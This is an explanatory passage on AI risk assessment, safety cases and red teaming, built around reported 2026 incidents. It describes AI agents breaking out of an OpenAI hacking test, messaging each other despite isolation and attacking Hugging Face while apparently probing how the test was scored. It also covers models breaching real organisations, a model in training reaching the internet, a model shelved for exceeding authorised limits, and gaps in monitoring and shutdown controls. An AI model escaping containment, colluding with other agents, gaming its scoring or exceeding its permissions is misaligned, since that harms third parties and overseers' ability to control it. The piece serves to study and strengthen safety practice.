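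OpenAI applied these levels to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It put other dangers, including long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards, in a "research" category, for which it was still developing threat models and tests. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework that relates its practices to California's law and the European Code.

Google DeepMind has a similar arrangement. Under the policy quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), when a model reaches an "alert threshold", the company makes a response plan, which internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review and approve.

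### The attack on Hugging Face

The 2026 incidents are the closest thing to a test of combining these methods, but they are case reports. An incident can prove that a gap existed, but not how often a combined assessment would prevent harm, because nobody has counted the tests in which nothing went wrong or the escapes that went unnoticed. Hindsight also makes it easy to name a method that would have found the cause.

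In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents when many of them broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents were probably responsible.

METR investigated separately and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

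At least three assumptions failed: that the agents couldn't get out, that they couldn't communicate, and that somebody would notice quickly if they did. Communication makes the risk of escape much worse, because once one agent finds a way out, it can tell the others. If each of 1,200 agents working alone had a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way out (an invented figure), there would be a 70% chance that at least one would find it. A safety argument based on tests of a single agent would not have accounted for this.

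In hindsight, having groups of agents red-team the test environment looks like the most direct way to expose the problem. A diagram of the control structure, as in the drone wargame, might also have led someone to ask which agents could pass information to which others. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI afterwards paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened and red-teamed its research environments. The pause suggests that earlier testing was insufficient, though it doesn't imply that OpenAI had done none.

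OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had concentrated on high-risk internal uses and the largest training runs, to cover more tool use by models. The behaviour fell largely under autonomy and the undermining of safeguards, two categories that the 2025 framework had left for research instead of tracking. Tracking them might not have prevented the attack, because listing a risk does not by itself secure a network.

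The test meant to produce evidence about danger was itself dangerous. The fictional developer would have made the same mistake, because its event tree begins with the model's release and so contains no probability for an accident during the earlier hacking exercises. The same problem occurred decades earlier in nuclear power, when the Chernobyl reactor exploded during a safety test.

### Misconfigured tests and missing filters

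Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the tests were misconfigured, the breaches dated back to April, and harmful software from one model ran on 15 systems.

The assumption that failed here was that the test would stay inside its boundaries. More attacks on the model's refusals would not have exposed the fault, because it was in the test setup. A deterministic check might have exposed it. Before each test, staff would run a harmless program that tries to reach an outside address, and they would start the test only if the program failed. This suggestion also benefits from hindsight, and the check would find only the kinds of connection its designers thought to try. But two companies made similar mistakes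 within a few months, so leaving a test environment unsealed was probably not an extremely rare mistake.

Anthropic's other lapse involved its filters that block help with biological weapons. The company first released models with these filters in May 2025, and The Next Web reports that they were off for 133 million chats with contractors over the following eleven months. Most of those chats were presumably ordinary work, not dangerous requests. ai.rud.is notes that when Anthropic discovered the gap, it also revised its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons for the worse.

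A red team could have attacked the public product every day of those eleven months and found the filters working. The developer might have found the gap by listing every route by which people reach the model and sending a test request that the filters should block down each one every week. A safety case that claims the filters block most attempts must also claim that they are running on every route, and the second claim is much easier to verify. The developer deserves some credit for reporting the gap itself, since outsiders would have had no obvious way to discover it.

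### Safety cases before training

On 20 September, two months after the first escape, an OpenAI model in training got past the company's network isolation through a configuration fault and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Continued red teaming and stricter isolation had not prevented another escape, though one more incident is too little evidence to tell whether they had made escapes rarer.

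Eight days later OpenAI published more ambitious guidelines. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because rigorous safety arguments are harder to make for AI than for aircraft or reactors.

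The documentation has to cover three requirements: training should not reward cheating, the environment should contain the model, and monitoring should catch what gets through. Developers should also track whether models recognise tests, and keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions. After a safety analysis, they should red-team the environment with versions of the model saved partway through training, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains. The safety analysis matters after July, because the red-teaming could itself go wrong.

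卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the review procedure in detail. A team member who didn't write the safety case writes a "dissent report", which looks for flaws in the argument and independently assesses the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders from research and safety, and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone finds a new flaw that might invalidate the argument, a plan for pausing every affected run takes effect. Training also pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

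This largely answers Leveson's objection, because one person's task is to show that the system is unsafe. But that person works for the same company and probably knows the same tests. Auditors are supposed to get enough access to check the case, which would help more. The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not later use of the model. OpenAI was still putting them into practice when it published them, so they are evidence of what it intends to do.

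By November, OpenAI described safety cases as a process it had introduced. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the July failures that developers should not rely on isolation alone, and recommends training frontier models without live internet access. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models now continually try to reach the internet, break through security boundaries and contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. It is sensible to test for what went wrong in July, but the next failure may be of another kind.

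The company also built a control that stops further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order, IT之家 reports. Deciding to give the order could take far longer, because under the August rules an alert could arrive up to 30 minutes after the first sign of trouble, and staff had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. A fault tree with a time limit on each step would show that these two steps deserve more attention than the shutdown itself. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security.

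### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026. On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. In November, OpenAI cited the model as an example of holding back a release when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

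At least according to the company and the press, a test result in this case changed a decision that was expensive to change. The result concerned the model's behaviour as well as its capabilities, so a policy based only on capability thresholds might have allowed the release once the required safeguards were in place.

The decision against an October release does not show that combining methods works. Neither account explains whether anyone compared the test results with a risk estimate, or whether a safety case failed. Nobody can know whether the decision prevented a disaster or only delayed a useful product. Companies also delay models for other reasons. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic put off the first stage of training for new models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incidents.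 The number of pauses would therefore be a poor measure of how well risk assessment works.

The same article describes OpenAI's latest proposal, from its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. Companies would have to show, under industry-wide standards, that they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross a capability threshold. For the first threshold, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

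The thresholds would use several evaluations, with "perplexity" as the basis. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, so it is another capability score. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published values for its own models, but outsiders can't verify them because OpenAI calculated them with internal code.
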